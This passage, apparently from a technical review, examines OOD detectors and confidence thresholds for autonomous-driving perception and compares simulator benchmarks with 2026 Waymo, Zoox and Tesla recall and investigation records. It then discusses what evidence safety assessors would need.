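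Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested embeddings from large pretrained vision models on a mixture of real and synthetic road images. Their monitor learns where the embeddings of the training images lie and flags a new image that falls in a sparse region. The simplest of their five scores is

c(x) = cos(f, f̄),

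where f is the embedding of the new image, f̄ is the average embedding of the training images, and a low value means unfamiliar. The most elaborate uses a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping from the embeddings to a standard normal distribution and so gives each image a probability density.

They report that pretrained embeddings outperformed existing detection methods, both for new objects and for changes in appearance. They also found that a separate network, which labels every pixel as road, car and so on, did better once the images flagged by the monitor were removed. The monitor had no access to that network, but its alarms must have coincided with some of the network's errors, which is more useful evidence than a detection rate alone.

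The benchmark still only partly tests real weather. One of its fog sets, Foggy Cityscapes, consists of clear photographs with computed fog added. This fog is uniform and appears only in daytime scenes. In the test with real obstacles, the familiar images come from Cityscapes and the unfamiliar ones from Lost and Found. Keser and colleagues chose these two collections for their similar conditions, but a monitor could still respond to some difference between them instead of to the obstacles.

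Two sets of real road images can differ greatly. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Oksuz and others, in which an object detector trained on nuImages missed 58% of the objects in another set of real road images. Some of the apparent gap between simulator and road may therefore be the usual loss of accuracy when a network is moved to new streets and a new camera.

Taylor and colleagues themselves use only real images, from DAWN and from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They don't try to recognise unfamiliar scenes. They ask how an existing object detector should set its confidence threshold once the weather is known. For each kind of weather, they choose the highest threshold τ that satisfies

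n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration images, R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in them, and α is the permitted share, here 20%. With 99 calibration images, for instance, R could be at most 19.2%. If new images are exchangeable with the calibration images from the same weather, the expected share of missed objects is then at most 20%.

On DAWN, the separate thresholds missed about 19% of objects in every kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. A single threshold for all weather missed 25% in fog. Results were much worse at night. A threshold calibrated on clear days in BDD100K missed 28% to 36% of objects, and thresholds calibrated on night images met the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image.

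These figures show the limits of an alarm that names its cause. A car that correctly recognises darkness can switch to its night threshold, but it will then have to avoid dozens of nonexistent objects in each frame. Taylor and colleagues propose directly choosing the balance between missed objects and false detections. If a missed object is as bad as λ false detections, the program keeps a detection when its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), or 10% for λ = 9. They have planned an evaluation of this rule but not yet reported results.

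Their original method also needs to know the weather while the car is driving. The team tried to estimate it from camera images, but the estimators couldn't reliably distinguish fog from other conditions.

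## Reports from deployed vehicles and the use of detectors in safety arguments

Incidents on public roads can show how a complete car, with all its sensors and backup systems, handles an unfamiliar scene, which a recorded image can't. In the United States, companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the filings. For a company that owns its whole fleet, a recall can be just a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. The 2026 filings describe floods, roadworks, smoke and glare, and few of these scenes resemble the sudden jumps in rain and brightness used in simulator experiments.

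### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

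Detection worked here, but the car failed to respond correctly and kept going. An out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm would have added little, because it would have indicated only that the image was unusual, and the software already had more specific information.

While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrows the car's intended operating conditions (its operational design domain), but it doesn't make the car better at handling a flood. The weather rules also depend on knowing about a flood in time, so they have a detection delay too. That delay was too long in Atlanta on 20 May, when another empty Waymo got stuck in floodwater. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the company said the storm outpaced both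 the official flood warnings and its own triggers. The same storm completely submerged several ordinary cars.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

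Waymo gives two causes for the Bay Area events but does not say how many of the seven cars each one affected. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Only a failure of recognition could be an OOD problem, and even then "unfamiliar" is a doubtful description, because road cones are common. The software has to recognise that a row of cones closes a lane even though a car fits through the gaps. This is more like the problem of a stop sign on a billboard than that of heavy rain, and a detector that looks for unfamiliar image patches would probably miss it.

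Five events happened on one day and seven on another, which also suggests that cars with the same software repeat the same mistake. An assessor who treated a hundred successful cars as a hundred independent tests would therefore be overconfident.

The June software update improved how well cars recognize construction zones and made them slow down when they detect that they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, California, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company from the state's freeways. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still in development, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over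 closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It filed another the same day over how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

### Smoke and glare

The incident closest to the simulator experiments involved Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company. On 20 June, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, with no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and later reversed with guidance from a remote operator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox attributes the event to software that may not detect heavy smoke. The recall covered 105 vehicles. By 15 July, Zoox had released an update that improves on the smoke detection the cars already had at the time of the incident.

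In the tests by Kaur and colleagues, the β-VAE detector detected most of the rain but almost none of the fog. Smoke hides detail much as fog does, so a detector's success with simulated rain would be poor evidence that it could recognise a smoke-filled street.

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. A person has to supervise it and take over when it can't cope. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and mentions glare and airborne obscurants as typical conditions. Tesla had deployed a system to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system missed the problem or alerted the driver only just before the impact.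 According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear. According to a footnote, wipers may deal with general rain, headlights may deal with darkness, and exposure compensation may help with light shining into the camera. The inquiry therefore largely excludes ordinary rain, the condition that simulator studies have tested most.

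Simulators do offer rough counterparts to the reported conditions, but they leave out much of what made the real scenes dangerous.

| Condition on the road | Closest simulator test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | CARLA's puddle setting | Deep water, current and loss of grip |
| Closed freeway lanes | New objects, or signs in misleading places | The meaning of a whole layout of cones and signs |
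| Heavy smoke | Added fog | A dense local cloud with people and vehicles inside |
| Glare | Higher brightness across the image | A blinding patch beside deep shadow |

### What the reports cannot show about detectors

It is unclear from the Waymo and Zoox filings whether an OOD detector was running. The cars may have had no detector, or a detector may have missed the scene or raised an alarm that didn't change the car's behaviour. The incidents show that driverless cars need to recognise and respond to such scenes, but are not evidence for or against any particular detector.

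Tesla certainly had a detector, though perhaps not an OOD detector in the sense used here. The regulator asks how many of the detector's training images show fog, glare or airborne dust, which suggests that the detector, unlike most in the simulator studies, was trained on labelled examples of poor visibility.

The nine crashes can't be used to calculate a detection rate either. When a warning comes in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report, so the record omits most successful warnings. It may also omit some failures, because Tesla said gaps in its data and labels prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently.

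In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for most of the missing figures. These include the time from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, and the time from then until the driver gets an alert. They also include alarm thresholds, counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the miles driven in each mode. An engineer could use these figures to begin working out how often the alarm is right and how much warning it gives. NHTSA also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because a correct alarm does little good if the driver doesn't notice it. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

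### The crash record

Waymo's safety record is much better than its recalls alone would suggest. According to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the company's data indicate that, over 170 million driverless miles, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Potter reports that Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. These are the company's own comparisons, but Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the newspaper analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as its fleet there grew.

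The construction-zone events were also rare. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so the 13 events between 11 April and 18 May amount to about one per 200,000 trips. The rate must have been far higher among trips that passed freeway roadworks, since most trips don't pass any. The filing also mentions "other events" but doesn't include their number.

A vehicle can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious weakness in rare conditions, because it drives few miles in them. Crash statistics can also leave out dangerous events that don't end in a collision. Waymo's cars drove at speed into the closed lanes, where people might have been working, but the company reported no collisions there, so those events don't count against its crash record.

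### How Waymo describes its weather testing

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares its cars for snow. Waymo has driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy places, including upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It creates extreme situations, such as a loss of grip on ice, on closed courses. It then uses simulation to test rare events, like the once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans. When the system is ready, Waymo sets rules about the local conditions in which its cars may operate.

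The cars use cameras, radar and lidar, with heating and automatic cleaning to keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and it reduces speed when the tyres lose grip. Each car also shares weather data with the rest of the fleet in its city. Most of the cars in the simulator studies, by contrast, relied on one camera. An image that would make a camera-only network fail may do much less harm when radar and lidar still work.

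Simulation is only one part of this programme, which seems sensible given the gap between simulators and roads. Waymo describes the kinds of test it runs but gives no pass marks, error rates or detection delays, so an outsider can't judge the results. It also doesn't mention an OOD detector.

### Where a detector fits in a safety argument

A safety case has to cover the whole operational design domain, including any conditions the model hasn't learned. Hodge and colleagues trace gaps in what the model has learned to training data that may be missing or wrong, or to training that may fail even though the data were available. For instance, engineers might choose the training settings with the best overall score and get a network that never learned one particular traffic sign.

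A detector can help enforce the domain's boundary, and it can flag conditions inside the domain that the training data don't cover. It is much less likely to find a gap left by the training process. If images of the neglected sign were in the training data, a detector that measures distance from those data will rate the sign as familiar. Freeway roadworks may have been a gap of this kind for Waymo, though the filing doesn't contain enough detail to tell.

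At design time, engineers derive safety requirements for each learned component from the requirements for the whole car. They must show that the training data are complete, accurate, balanced and robust enough, and independent testers check the finished model. Hodge and colleagues propose OOD detection as one possible acceptance criterion for the software. For example, a company that wants to expand to a rainier city could run the detector on recordings from there. If the detector flagged a large share of the images, the training data would probably be incomplete. A small share would be weaker evidence that the data are complete, because the detector might not respond to the difference. With the β-VAE that rated a new town as more normal than the familiar ones, the training data would have passed this check.

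Once the cars are in service, monitoring tests whether the design assumptions still hold. Hodge and colleagues want the system to log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. They also want a strategy for responding to alerts that covers what to do immediately, how to assess the effect and how to correct the problem. Waymo did something similar in May when it restricted freeway driving, looked for the causes and updated its software. The November events showed that the update had not solved the problem.

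ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's design or specification is inadequate for the situation, even though no part is broken. It applies to design, testing and activities while the vehicles are in use. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including maintaining that safety after release. Neither prescribes a particular kind of OOD detector, so a manufacturer that relies on one has to justify the choice with its own evidence.

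### Evidence an assessor would need beyond simulation

California's conditions for lifting its freeway ban on Waymo are a useful model. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the company must provide evidence that its cars can both detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The flood recall shows why cars need to do both.

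For the detector itself, an assessor would need the number of false alarms per hour on new drives in the places where the cars will operate, with the alarm settings fixed beforehand. The detector's delay should be measured on the car's own computer while it runs all its normal programs at realistic speeds. The assessor would also need to know whether alarms coincide with perception errors, since braking for every unusual building does not make a car safer.

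Missed detections are harder to measure because real examples can be scarce. Zoox reviewed its records and found only one event like the one in the smoke. To support a claim that a detector misses fewer than 5% of smoke scenes, at 95% confidence, a company would need 59 independent scenes without a miss. It could stage them with real smoke on a closed course, but it would have to vary the density, light, wind and objects hidden inside, because repeated runs through the same cloud would mostly test the detector's consistency.
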